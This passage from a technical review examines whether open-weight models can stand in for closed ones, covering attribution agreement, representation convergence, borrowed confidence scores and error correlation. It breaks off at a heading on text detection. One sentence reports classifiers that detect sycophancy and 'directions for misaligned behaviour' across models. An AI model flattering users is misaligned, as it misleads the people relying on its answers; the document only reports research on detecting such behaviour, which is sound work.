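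Cross-level fidelity comes closest to what interpretability researchers want from a stand-in, because they study the open model's internals in the hope of learning what causes the closed model's behavior.

All four are squared correlations, written $r^2$. The correlation $r$ measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other. Its square is the share of the variation in one set that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit and 0 means no linear relationship. Rescaling either set doesn't change $r^2$, which is useful because some models have much more extreme log-odds than others. GPT-4.1's go beyond 30 on some prompts, while Llama 3.1-8B's stay below 10.

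### Eleven models and 3,270 questions

Chlenski and colleagues ran five open-weight models themselves: Llama 3.1-8B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used six other models through APIs that returned the top 19 log-probabilities. Three of these have secret weights: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The other three, Llama 3.1-70B, Llama 3.3-70B and Llama 4 Maverick, are open-weight. The team counted the two 70B models as closed because it lacked the capacity to run them. So only 15 of the study's 30 pairs of an "open" and a "closed" model include one with secret weights.

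The main test used BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a short passage. The models had to reply with just "true" or "false". The researchers deleted one sentence at a time from the instructions, the passage or the question and recorded the new log-odds, for a total of 27,516 deletions per model. They also tested deleting single words, using a random sample of 10,000 of the roughly 476,000 possible deletions.

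They repeated the analysis on three other benchmarks. ANLI has three rounds of increasing difficulty, in which the model judges whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. In WinoGrande, the model chooses which of two options fills a blank. RACE consists of reading-comprehension questions with four options. Because ANLI and RACE questions have more than two possible answers, the team compared the log-odds of all pairs of answers using a generalised version of $r^2$, whose values aren't directly comparable with ordinary $r^2$ values.

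| Median agreement | BoolQ, sentences | BoolQ, words | ANLI | WinoGrande | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, all pairs | 0.718 | 0.719 | 0.443–0.531 | 0.224 | 0.791 |
| Prediction, open to closed | 0.669 | 0.672 | 0.410–0.475 | 0.198 | 0.751 |
| Attribution, all pairs | 0.451 | 0.168 | 0.265–0.308 | 0.152 | 0.334 |
| Attribution, open to closed | 0.404 | 0.130 | 0.203–0.239 | 0.128 | 0.314 |
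| Average attention, open pairs | 0.904 | 0.801 | 0.948–0.950 | 0.852 | 0.905 |
| Average attention against another model's attributions | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.011–0.016 | 0.018 | 0.044 |

On BoolQ, two models' answers typically agree much more than their attributions of those answers to particular sentences. Across all benchmarks, prediction agreement was higher than attribution agreement in 360 of 385 comparisons. Both kinds of agreement are somewhat lower for open-to-closed pairs than for the average pair. An open model's attributions explain about 40% of the variation in a closed model's attributions ($r^2$ = 0.404).

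Attributions agree slightly more when models come from the same family. Llama 3.1-8B reached a median attribution agreement of 0.450 with the three larger Llama models, while open-to-closed pairs from different families reached 0.393. But the first figure is based on only three pairs.

### How much of the disagreement is noise?

Closed models don't return exactly the same log-probabilities every time, and no stand-in can predict this random variation, but it explains very little of the disagreement between models on BoolQ. Chlenski and colleagues ran every model five more times and calculated the highest agreement the noise would allow. This ceiling was 0.913 for the noisiest pair, GPT-4o with GPT-4.1. Correcting every pair for its own ceiling raised the median agreement from 0.451 to only 0.455.

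The reruns were also a small example of the versioning problem that Michaelov and colleagues describe. Gemini's results were identical in all five reruns but correlated at only 0.925 with the original run from about two months earlier, so Google had evidently changed something in between.

Two models' attributions can agree for reasons unrelated to what a sentence says, for example because deleting the question disrupts both models. To estimate this baseline agreement, the researchers shuffled one model's attributions among sentences with the same role and position, in prompts where both models had given the same answers. The baseline was 0.175, more than a third of the observed 0.451, and nearly all of it came from deleting the question. When they looked only at sentences from the passage, the baseline fell to 0.017, while the observed agreement fell only to 0.404, or 0.365 for open-to-closed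 pairs. The passage figures are probably the best to quote, since most people who ask why a model gave an answer want to know which evidence it relied on.

Noise doesn't explain the drop in agreement to 0.168 at word level either. Open models give exactly reproducible results, and agreement between pairs of them fell just as sharply, from 0.399 to 0.165. Deleting one word usually leaves a sentence understandable, so the measured effect may mostly be each model's own reaction to odd grammar. Whatever the cause, we can learn little about GPT-4o from a word-by-word explanation taken from Qwen.

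Missing data are a bigger worry, because an API that returns 19 tokens sometimes omits a label. On BoolQ, between 0.2% and 9.4% of label scores were missing, depending on the model. The researchers excluded those cases, which are the ones where the closed model was most certain, so the results don't cover them well. On ANLI, between 13.5% and 51% of the scores were missing, and the researchers filled them in with a value just below the lowest one observed, so the ANLI figures for closed models are weaker evidence.

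### Attention agrees, but explains little

Researchers have often treated attention weights as a sign of which text is important to a model. These weights agree very closely across the open models, with a median of 0.904 on BoolQ. Even the smallest Qwen model, whose answers and attributions agreed poorly with those of the other models, attends to much the same text as the larger Qwen models.

Yet the attention pattern of one model predicts almost none of another's attributions (0.002), partly because attention is never negative, whereas a sentence can push an answer either way. Average attention accounted for about 20% of the variation in the size of a sentence's effect, regardless of direction. For passage sentences the figure was 14%, or 11% after adjusting for longer sentences getting more attention. So attention carries some information about how much a sentence matters but almost none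 about which answer it supports.

Chlenski and colleagues call this an *access-validity inversion*: signals that require access to the internals are stable across models but reveal little about causes, while simple deletions, which work through an API, measure causes directly. The evidence supports this better for attention than for internals in general. Another internal signal is the perturbation magnitude, which is how far a deletion moves the final representation. Over all sentences, a stand-in's perturbation magnitudes explained only 10.8% of the size of another model's attributions, mostly because deleting part of the instructions moves the representation a long way but hardly affects the answer. On passage sentences, they explained a useful 42.5%. An earlier abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity*, on the ICML conference website, lists both perturbation magnitudes and attention as weak predictors,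 but the revised abstract lists only attention.

Open models' values for alignment, the other component of an attribution, agree poorly (0.201 over all sentences, 0.137 on passages). The models thus tend to be similar in how much a sentence changes their final representation but differ in whether that change bears on the answer.

The team also left the text of 400 ANLI questions unchanged and rewrote the instructions, using an automatic tool that searches for better prompts. Under the new instructions, the models' answers became more alike, with mean prediction agreement rising from 0.385 to 0.480. But the shifts that the new instructions caused in one model hardly matched the shifts in another (0.092). Even GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which come from the same company and agreed at 0.84 on answers, matched at only 0.095 on shifts. Instructions tuned for one model also lowered the accuracy of other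 models by an average of 1.4 percentage points.

### The correction

The comparison between 0.718 and 0.451 suggests that models agree on answers for different reasons, but the revised version shows that the two figures are not on a common scale. The ICML abstract had firmly concluded that prediction fidelity "substantially overstates" the agreement on behaviour.

BoolQ mixes questions whose correct answer is "true" with questions whose correct answer is "false", and this inflates the correlation between two models' log-odds. If both models give log-odds of about +5 to the first kind and −5 to the second, each with independent random variation (standard deviation about 2), their log-odds are uncorrelated within either group. But over all questions together, $r^2$ is about 0.74, because both models usually get the answer right. Attributions are differences between the log-odds with and without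 a sentence, so the +5 or −5 cancels and doesn't inflate their correlation.

Chlenski and colleagues therefore computed both measures separately for each true answer:

| BoolQ questions | Prediction | Attribution | Pairs (of 55) with higher prediction agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 |
| True answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 |
| True answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 |
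| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 |

The gap between prediction agreement and attribution agreement nearly closes among questions with the same correct answer, and it reverses when both models are right. Pairs of one open and one closed model show the same pattern. On questions that both models correctly answer "true", these pairs have a prediction agreement of 0.188 and an attribution agreement of 0.533.

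Keeping only the questions that both models get right narrows the range of log-odds, which lowers a correlation more or less automatically, so the reversal doesn't prove that explanations transfer better than answers. The researchers present this comparison as a diagnostic, which seems right.

After the correction, attribution agreement still falls between about 0.43 and 0.56 in every row of the table, but the gap between it and prediction agreement does not hold. On average, an open model's attributions are a decent guide to another model's, with a correlation of roughly 0.7, but they are a risky guide to any single sentence. The correction also shows that models that agree on an answer agree poorly on how confident to be in it, which matters for anyone who wants to use Llama 2's confidence scores in place of GPT-4's.

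The overall prediction score is still useful for choosing a stand-in. Across the 55 pairs, its rank correlation with attribution agreement was 0.94, so pairs that give more similar answers also tend to have more similar attributions. Some of this correlation presumably comes from the smallest Qwen model, which does badly on both measures.

Agreement on answers also seems to depend heavily on the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In the instruction-tuned Qwen models, the log-odds for true and false questions moved further apart as the models grew, but in the versions without that training they stayed near zero at every size. A base model would probably have been a much worse stand-in on this task.

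### When Qwen explains GPT-4o

Results differ widely between prompts, so Chlenski and colleagues looked for a way to tell in advance when a stand-in can be trusted. For each prompt, they measured how much each passage sentence pushed Qwen 2.5-14B, the best open stand-in for GPT-4o, towards the answer it gave. The largest of these values is Qwen's *support* on that prompt, and a high value means that the answer depends heavily on one sentence.

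On the third of prompts with the highest support, the passage sentence that most influenced Qwen also most influenced GPT-4o in 82% of cases. The match rate was 47% on the other prompts and roughly 59% overall. On the top third, choosing a sentence at random would have matched 29% of the time, and choosing the one that shares the most words with the question, which requires no model, would have matched 63% of the time. Qwen therefore beat word-matching by 19 percentage points on those prompts, and its attributions also show how strongly each sentence matters and in which direction.

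The pattern held for the other targets, and for Llama 3.1-8B as the stand-in:

| Target | Qwen 2.5-14B: top third / rest | Llama 3.1-8B: top third / rest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% / 47% | 79% / 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% / 43% | 70% / 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 83% / 46% | 81% / 43% |
| Three larger Llama models | 81–86% / 50–53% | 81–84% / 45–48% |

Two of the six API models agreed with each other on the top sentence 78% of the time on Qwen's high-support prompts, and 49% of the time on the rest. By this measure, Qwen is about as good a stand-in for GPT-4o as another large commercial model. Much of the apparent failure of stand-ins occurs because some questions have no single decisive sentence.

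The stand-in's confidence does not help in picking trustworthy prompts. The top-sentence match did not improve on the prompts where the stand-in was most confident, for any of the twelve combinations of stand-in and target. A model can be very confident in an answer that depends on several sentences, or on the question alone.

Support is useful in practice because researchers can compute it without any data from the target model. They could calculate it for prompts given to Claude, which returns no log-probabilities. But the 82% figure comes from models for which the match could be checked, so applying it to Claude would be a guess.

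The method also has two weaknesses. First, the stand-in answers "true" to 82–86% of the high-support prompts. A passage usually states a true fact in one sentence, whereas a "false" answer often depends on what the passage leaves out, and deleting text cannot identify a missing sentence. Second, on prompts that Qwen answered "false", the match on the top third was only 53–68%.

Qwen was also a weak stand-in when a target made a mistake that Qwen didn't. When both got a question wrong in the same way, their top sentences matched in 66–80% of the high-support cases, compared with 40–49% when only the target was wrong, which is no better than on ordinary prompts. An open model is therefore least informative about mistakes it doesn't share with the closed model, which are often the ones researchers most want to explain.

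### Limits of the study

Everything above concerns tasks with a short list of possible answers, but most people use language models for open-ended text. Log-odds give a clear score for "true" against "false", but there is no equally simple score for an essay or a piece of code. Chlenski and colleagues leave open-ended text to later work.

Deleting sentences also tests only one type of explanation. It shows which input mattered, but not what the model did with it. Interpretability researchers more often intervene on the internals, for instance by copying an activation from one run of a model into another and checking whether the answer changes. Only the developer can do this on a closed model, so the study can't show whether a circuit found in Qwen exists in GPT-4o. A passage with a missing sentence is also unusual text, and models may react to the gap as well as to the missing information.

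The choice of targets is narrow and already dated. Claude and the early GPT-5 models are absent because they return no log-probabilities. None of the closed targets reasons in writing before answering in this test, because the researchers use the log-probabilities of the first token. How well a small open model explains a frontier reasoning model is unknown, and there is little reason to expect it to do better than it did on GPT-4o.

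Meta has an interest in open-weight models looking useful, and half of the study's supposedly closed targets are Meta's own models. But the results mostly caution against stand-ins, so there is little sign that this interest shaped them, and the code and results are public. The researchers disclose that a language model wrote most of the two appendices containing the correction and the case study, and that they then checked and edited the text. This is no great concern for the correction, because its arithmetic is simple, but both analyses are worth repeating independently.

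### Do models converge on the same representations?

If all good language models developed much the same internals, it would hardly matter which one a researcher studied. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known version of this idea. It proposes that neural networks trained on different data, and even different kinds of data, such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, training data are the shadows, and models recover more of the reality behind them as they improve.

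Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. Fewer solutions work for a model that has to do many tasks than for a model with one task. Larger models are better at finding the best solution, if there is one. And deep networks are biased toward simple solutions, of which there are fewer.

Huh and colleagues' main evidence compares language models with vision models, using Wikipedia images and captions. For each image-caption pair, they find the caption's nearest neighbours in the language model and the image's nearest neighbours in the vision model, then count how many pairs appear in both lists. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

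Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) provide part of the missing baseline for these scores in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They show that two unrelated models would share a fraction $k/(n-1)$ of their neighbours by chance, where $k$ is the number of neighbours and $n$ the number of items. Their repeat of the experiment used 10 neighbours and 1,024 items, so the chance level was about 0.01. A score of 0.16 would be far above that, even though the models would share fewer than two neighbours in ten.

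Other measures of similarity fared worse. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities between all pairs of items at once, including distant ones. Gröger and colleagues found that it gives wide models high scores even when they have nothing in common. Reporting the best match among many layers inflates the scores further, and deeper models have more layers to search. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items of one model many times and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85.

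They conclude that models converge on which things are close to each other but not on the overall layout, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank criteria for agreement between models from weak to strong. They argue that the Platonic hypothesis claims the strongest kind of agreement, but its evidence comes from shared neighbours, a criterion near the weak end.

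Shared neighbours are compatible with the low attribution agreement that Chlenski and colleagues measured. Two models may both place a passage about volcanoes next to one about earthquakes, but react differently when a sentence is removed from the volcano passage. Chlenski and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't require the models to differ deeply.

### Early layers, late layers and shared features

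Findings about some parts of a model may transfer better than findings about others. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict from the activations whether the model would get the problem right. The average similarity (CKA) between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They infer that findings about how models process their input should carry over to other models, while findings about reasoning in late layers are unlikely to.

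That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the contrast suggests. In the same study, randomly initialised models scored higher (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), which is the kind of inflation Gröger and colleagues warn about. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski and colleagues also estimated the log-odds at each layer of five open models and found that agreement on answers and attributions is low in the early layers and rises in the second half. The two findings can both be true. Early layers may have a similar overall layout without yet containing anything that resembles an answer, and late layers may differ in most respects while agreeing along the one direction that separates "true" from "false".

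Results also depend on which concepts are tested. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that related concepts formed clear clusters in three of four models, but true synonyms with different wording did so only in Mistral. This suggests that part of the similarity between models comes from words appearing together in the training data rather than from shared representations of meaning.

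Other researchers look for individual *features*, patterns of activation that correspond to a recognisable concept. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Dictionaries trained separately on different models only partly match. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) instead trained one dictionary on four small models at once, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. It reproduced the activations with 96.6% of the accuracy of separate dictionaries, and its entries were 1.8 times as strongly correlated across models as entries matched after separate training. Descriptions of the entries also carried over between models.

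This shows that a common vocabulary for the four models exists, which wasn't guaranteed. It doesn't show that the models would have arrived at it on their own, because the training rewards agreement, and Ognev and colleagues claim only that such a dictionary can be learned. All four models also have about a billion parameters.

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, connected five models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters through a shared space. Each model has a small translator into and out of that space. They trained simple classifiers on four of the models to detect nine properties, including refusal, toxicity and sycophancy, then applied them unchanged to the fifth, OLMo. The classifiers averaged 0.966 on the original four and 0.959 on OLMo, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Results like this make it less surprising that researchers have found similar directions for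 misaligned behaviour in several models.

However, these five models had already passed a test. Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map from each candidate's activations to those of a Llama model, then checked how often the map could pick out the matching text among 4,096. Some candidates succeeded at least 90% of the time and the rest at most 5%, and only the first group entered the study. The test is quick to run on an open-weight model and requires no labelled data, but it needs the model's activations, so nobody outside OpenAI or Google can find out which group GPT or Gemini would belong to.

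## Borrowing a confidence score for GPT-4 from Llama 2

A model's log-probabilities can help users decide which of its answers to double-check, but in November 2023 OpenAI still withheld GPT-4's. Two papers from that year tried using a Llama model's probabilities as a substitute for a GPT model's, with results that seem to conflict. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) found that Llama 2's probabilities were a slightly better guide to GPT-4's mistakes than GPT-4's own stated confidence. Eight months earlier, *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) had found that LLaMA's probabilities were a much worse guide to GPT-3's mistakes than GPT-3's own probabilities.

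### Llama 2 rates the questions, GPT-4 answers them

In *selective classification*, a model answers only the questions on which its confidence is highest and leaves the rest to a person. *Coverage* is the share of questions it answers. Shrivastava and colleagues' main measure, the AUC, is the model's accuracy on the answered questions, $A(c)$, averaged over every level of coverage $c$:

$$\text{AUC} = \int_0^1 A(c)\, dc$$

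Suppose a model gets three questions out of four right. If its wrong answer has the lowest confidence, its accuracy on its one, two, three and four most confident answers is 100%, 100%, 100% and 75%, which averages 94%. If the wrong answer has the highest confidence, the average is 48%. Random confidence scores give 75% on average, the same as the model's overall accuracy.

Shrivastava and colleagues used up to 250 questions from each of twelve multiple-choice datasets. Eight came from the exam collection MMLU, on subjects from law to abstract algebra, and the others covered medicine, common sense, general knowledge and popular misconceptions. GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B answered each question separately. The probability Llama 2 gave to its own choice served as the confidence score for GPT-4's answer, even if the two models had chosen differently.

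The table also gives the AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer has a higher score than a random wrong one. Unlike the AUC, it doesn't rise just because the model is more accurate.

| Source of the confidence score | AUC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 73.5% | 0.500 |
| GPT-4 states a number from 0 to 1 | 80.5% | 0.650 |
| Llama 2's probability | 82.1% | 0.657 |
| GPT-4's number, with Llama 2 breaking ties | 83.0% | 0.692 |
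| Weighted mixture of the two | 83.4% | 0.699 |
| GPT-4's numbers from repeated sampling | 82.8% | 0.719 |
| Repeated sampling mixed with Llama 2 | 84.6% | 0.741 |

Given GPT-4's accuracy on each dataset, a perfect ranking would have an average AUC of about 95%. GPT-4's stated confidence closes about a third of the gap between a random ranking and a perfect one, Llama 2 alone closes about two fifths, and the best combination closes about half.

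Llama 2's confidence scores had a higher AUC than GPT-4's stated confidence on nine of the twelve datasets, but the difference in average AUROC is small enough to be chance. The evidence that Llama 2 predicts GPT-4's mistakes better than GPT-4 does is therefore weak. There is stronger evidence that Llama 2's scores add useful information to GPT-4's stated confidence, since combining the two improved the AUC on all twelve datasets. Shrivastava and colleagues apparently chose the weights for this combination (0.4 on Llama 2) using the same questions they tested it on, which slightly inflates its results.

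Llama 2's probabilities were also more useful for ranking GPT-4's answers than for estimating how often they were right. On average, they differed from GPT-4's accuracy by 24 percentage points, compared with 16 for the confidence GPT-4 stated itself. On the general-knowledge set, where GPT-4 got 94% right, Llama 2's gap was 37 points. So a Llama 2 probability of 60% does not mean that GPT-4 has a 60% chance of being right.

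### Shared difficulty and broken ties

Shrivastava and colleagues attribute the result to the same questions being hard for both models. Llama 2 can't answer many of the hard questions, but it spreads its probability over several options on them, and GPT-4 presumably does the same. They couldn't check this for GPT-4 because its probabilities were hidden. Their evidence is that the two models tend to fail on the same questions. The correlation between which questions GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B got right was 0.39, against 0.19 for the smaller Llama 2 13B, which was also a worse stand-in.

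A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, turns these correlations into something easier to picture. If two models have error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the share of questions that both get wrong is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2, \qquad \text{where } s_i = \sqrt{p_i - p_i^2}$$

GPT-4 got 26.5% of the questions wrong and Llama 2 70B got 41.2% wrong. If their errors were independent, both models would fail on 10.9% of questions. The correlation between their errors adds 8.5 points, for a total of about 19%. Llama 2 70B therefore failed on roughly 73% of the questions that GPT-4 got wrong and 30% of those it got right. For the 13B model, the figures are 69% and 47%. These estimates are rough because the accuracies are averages over datasets, but they suggest that the larger model was better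 mainly because it failed less often on questions that GPT-4 got right.

Much of the benefit of mixing comes simply from breaking ties. GPT-4 used only eight different confidence values across all twelve datasets and stated 0.9 for half of the questions, so its stated confidence couldn't rank those questions against each other. Llama 2 produced 1,456 different values. If GPT-4 states 0.9 for two answers and Llama 2's probabilities for them are 0.8 and 0.3, giving Llama 2 a weight of only 0.001 produces combined scores of 0.8999 and 0.8994. The first answer now ranks higher, and both still rank above any answer for which GPT-4 stated 0.8. Breaking ties this way gave 86% of the best mixture's AUC improvement, without any tuning.

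### LLaMA rates GPT-3's words

Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Human annotators labelled each of the 1,908 sentences and found only 27% fully accurate. The researchers then tested whether they could distinguish accurate sentences from inaccurate ones using token probabilities, both GPT-3's own and those LLaMA-30B assigned to the same text.

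They tried two kinds of score, surprisal and *entropy*. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words, regardless of which word follows. In the table, the columns on true sentences show average precision, on which guessing would score 27%. The correlations compare each passage's score with the annotators' rating of how inaccurate it was.

| Score | True sentences: GPT-3 | True sentences: LLaMA | Correlation: GPT-3 | Correlation: LLaMA |
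|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average surprisal | 54.0% | 41.3% | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Highest surprisal | 50.5% | 31.1% | 0.58 | −0.23 |
| Average entropy | 52.1% | 43.0% | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Highest entropy | 50.3% | 37.9% | 0.52 | 0.36 |

LLaMA did worse in every comparison, and by one measure its score went in the wrong direction. Other stand-ins did even worse, with correlations for average surprisal of −0.03 for LLaMA-7B and −0.32 for OPT-30B, an older model from Meta. Manakul and colleagues attribute this to differences in style. If GPT-3 phrases things in a way that is unlikely under the stand-in, even ordinary words get a low probability. Content probably matters too, because a true biography is full of specific names and dates to which a weaker model assigns low probability, while an invented one may be more generic.

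LLaMA did best with entropy. Its average entropy matched GPT-3's at finding false sentences (80.8% against 80.7%, compared with 73% for guessing). However, GPT-3's API returned probabilities for only five tokens per position, which put GPT-3's entropy scores at a disadvantage.

The dataset may also favour GPT-3's own probabilities. Friel and Sanyal (2023), in *ChainPoll*, noticed that some of the accurate passages were Wikipedia articles that GPT-3 had memorised word for word, and a model gives memorised text unusually high probability. They work for Galileo, which sells a rival detection method. In their own tests, they scored answers from gpt-3.5-turbo with the probabilities of three other OpenAI models. The choice of model made little difference, but the best score reached an AUROC of only 0.55.

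### Why the two results can both be true

The two papers compared their stand-ins with different baselines, which alone could explain the conflict. Shrivastava and colleagues also tested text-davinci-003, the model that wrote Manakul's passages. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.504, about the same as guessing, while its own probabilities reached 0.717. A stand-in could easily score higher than the stated confidence but lower than the probabilities. At the time, nobody outside OpenAI could compare a stand-in with GPT-4's own probabilities.

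The tasks also differ. A multiple-choice question has a few fixed options, so style hardly matters, whereas a biography can be worded in many ways.

The third difference is what the stand-in rates. Llama 2 rated its own answer to each question, but LLaMA rated the words that GPT-3 had written. An invented example with five questions shows why this matters:

| Question | Correct answer | Target's answer | Stand-in's answer (confidence) | Stand-in's probability for the target's answer |
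|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A (95%) | 95% |
| 2 | C | **B** | C (85%) | 10% |
| 3 | D | D | D (70%) | 70% |
| 4 | A | A | B (50%) | 30% |
| 5 | D | **C** | A (35%) | 25% |

The questions get harder from top to bottom, and the stand-in's confidence in its own answers falls. The target gets questions 2 and 5 wrong (in bold). A user who double-checks every answer with a score below 60% catches the mistake on question 5 but also checks question 4 unnecessarily. The user misses the mistake on question 2, which has a score of 85%, because the question is easy and the error is peculiar to the target. The stand-in ranks the questions perfectly by difficulty, but its AUROC for the target's mistakes is only 0.67, about the same as Llama 2's for GPT-4.

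Rating the target's answer fixes this. The score for question 2 drops to 10%, and both mistakes now rank below all the correct answers. The method still fails when the stand-in is confidently wrong. If the stand-in had given 90% to B on question 4 and 5% to A, the target's correct answer of A would have ranked last.

This may also be why entropy worked better for LLaMA than surprisal did. Entropy measures how hard the next word is to predict, regardless of which word GPT-3 produced, so it resembles Llama 2's rating of a question.

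### Do models make the same mistakes?

Llama 2's confidence score can substitute for GPT-4's only if the two models have difficulty with the same questions. The substitution fails if they also confidently choose the same wrong answer, because neither model's confidence score would then indicate the error.

Language models often give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question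 on a Colombian law test picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Recent closed models show the same pattern. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the questions, whereas a statistical model that allowed for correlated errors predicted 2.3%. No stand-in chosen from the 67 could have answered those questions correctly.

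Choosing a stand-in from a different model family does not help much. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of 15 open-weight models to judge whether statements were true. With one type of classifier, pairs of models from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but the share of false statements that both classified as true was only slightly lower (8.9% against 9.8%). With another type, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families.

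### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Proxy Confidence*, by three Amazon researchers (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026), is the most direct recent test. Its main targets were two models from an unnamed closed frontier family, working as agents that wrote code and called software tools. The stand-ins were usually open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers had each stand-in rate the target's output, using either the probability it assigned to the output's exact words or the probability it gave "yes" against "no" when asked whether the output was correct.

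The yes-or-no method beat the target's stated confidence by only 0.022 in AUROC over five datasets. The gap was much wider on 139 solutions to hard programming problems, where the method scored 0.825 and stated confidence scored 0.598, although the stand-in there was a large open-weight model. Part of the advantage comes from using a probability instead of a stated number. Replacing a Qwen model's stated confidence with its own probability of "yes" raised its AUROC by 0.09 to 0.18 on five of six datasets, which fits the 2023 finding that stated numbers are too coarse.

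Repeated sampling had worked well with GPT-4 but mostly failed on these newer models. The models repeated the same tool call in 94–96% of cases, so there was little variation to measure. On one set of tool calls, sampling reached an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 for the borrowed probabilities.

Zhao and colleagues also found the reversed signal that Manakul and colleagues had seen. On some tasks, the stand-in gave higher probability to wrong calls with default values than to correct calls with unusual ones. Zhao and colleagues recommend checking the score's direction on labelled examples for each task before relying on it.

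None of this shows how a borrowed score compares with the target's own probabilities. Gorbett and Jana (2026) could make that comparison in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* because all their models were open-weight. Neither score was better in every test. On MMLU, the stand-in's surprisal at the target's answer had a mean AUROC of 0.73, against 0.60 for the target's own entropy. On trivia questions without a supporting text, the target's entropy was slightly better (0.78 against 0.75). On trivia questions with a supporting text, for one pair of models with almost equal accuracy, the stand-in's score was worse than guessing (0.42), while the target's entropy had an AUROC of 0.85.

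Two other papers borrow more than a raw probability. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, trained a separate model on the responses of seven language models to predict which were correct. It reached an AUROC of 0.862 on new responses from the same seven and worked to some extent on thirteen models not used in training. The 0.862 is well above Llama 2's 0.657, but the questions differ and only the predictor was trained on past mistakes. Liu, Xu and Li (2025), in *Token Signature*, used votes from four small open-weight models to decide whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini should reason step by step or answer directly. This cut token use by 35.8% while accuracy stayed high. Some of that saving may come from recognising the type of question, since step-by-step reasoning helps with mathematics far more than with common sense.

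### When the target is far stronger

Shrivastava and colleagues used Llama 2 70B for three closed models, and its advantage shrank as the target improved:

| Target | Accuracy | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of Llama 2's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 58.1% | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Claude 1.3 | 65.5% | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 | 73.5% | 0.65 | 0.66 |

For comparison, Llama 2's probabilities had an AUROC of 0.74 for its own answers. Three targets are too few to establish a trend, but there is good reason to expect one. Llama 2 failed on 41% of the questions, and by the estimate above, GPT-4 was wrong on nearly half of those. A target with 95% accuracy would be wrong on at most 12% of them, even if all its mistakes were on questions Llama 2 also failed. If each Llama 2 failure were treated as a warning, at least seven out of eight warnings would then be false alarms. Llama 2's confidence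 is finer-grained than right or wrong, so it could do somewhat better, but it would have to be lower on questions that are hard for a frontier model than on questions that are hard only for Llama 2.

Rating the target's own words has the opposite problem, because a weak stand-in can assign low probability to correct answers it hasn't learned. Gorbett and Jana tested only stand-ins that were at least as accurate as their targets, but a stand-in for a closed frontier model is usually weaker. On trivia questions, the stand-in worked better when its lead in accuracy was larger, with a mean AUROC of 0.78 for large gaps and 0.59 for small ones. On MMLU, the size of the gap made no difference.

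The 2023 result for Llama 2 therefore probably doesn't extend usefully to the strongest closed models of 2026. Zhao and colleagues show that the general method has held up better with newer stand-ins, but they tested only one closed family and withheld its name, so readers can't tell how far ahead of the stand-in it was. A stand-in with 14 billion parameters did as well as one with 32 billion when the method was to score the target's exact words, but the larger one did better in six of nine comparisons when the method was to judge whether the output was correct. A weaker model may be able to judge a stronger model's code, because judging code is often easier than writing it, but it has no such advantage on a factual question whose answer it has never learned.

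## Scoring text written by closed models with open ones

Users of a closed model can still see the text it writes, and an open model can compute a log-probability for every word of that text. Many detectors of machine-written text run a passage by an unknown author through an open model and decide from the log-probabilities whether a person or a machine wrote it.

### How Fast-DetectGPT scores a passage

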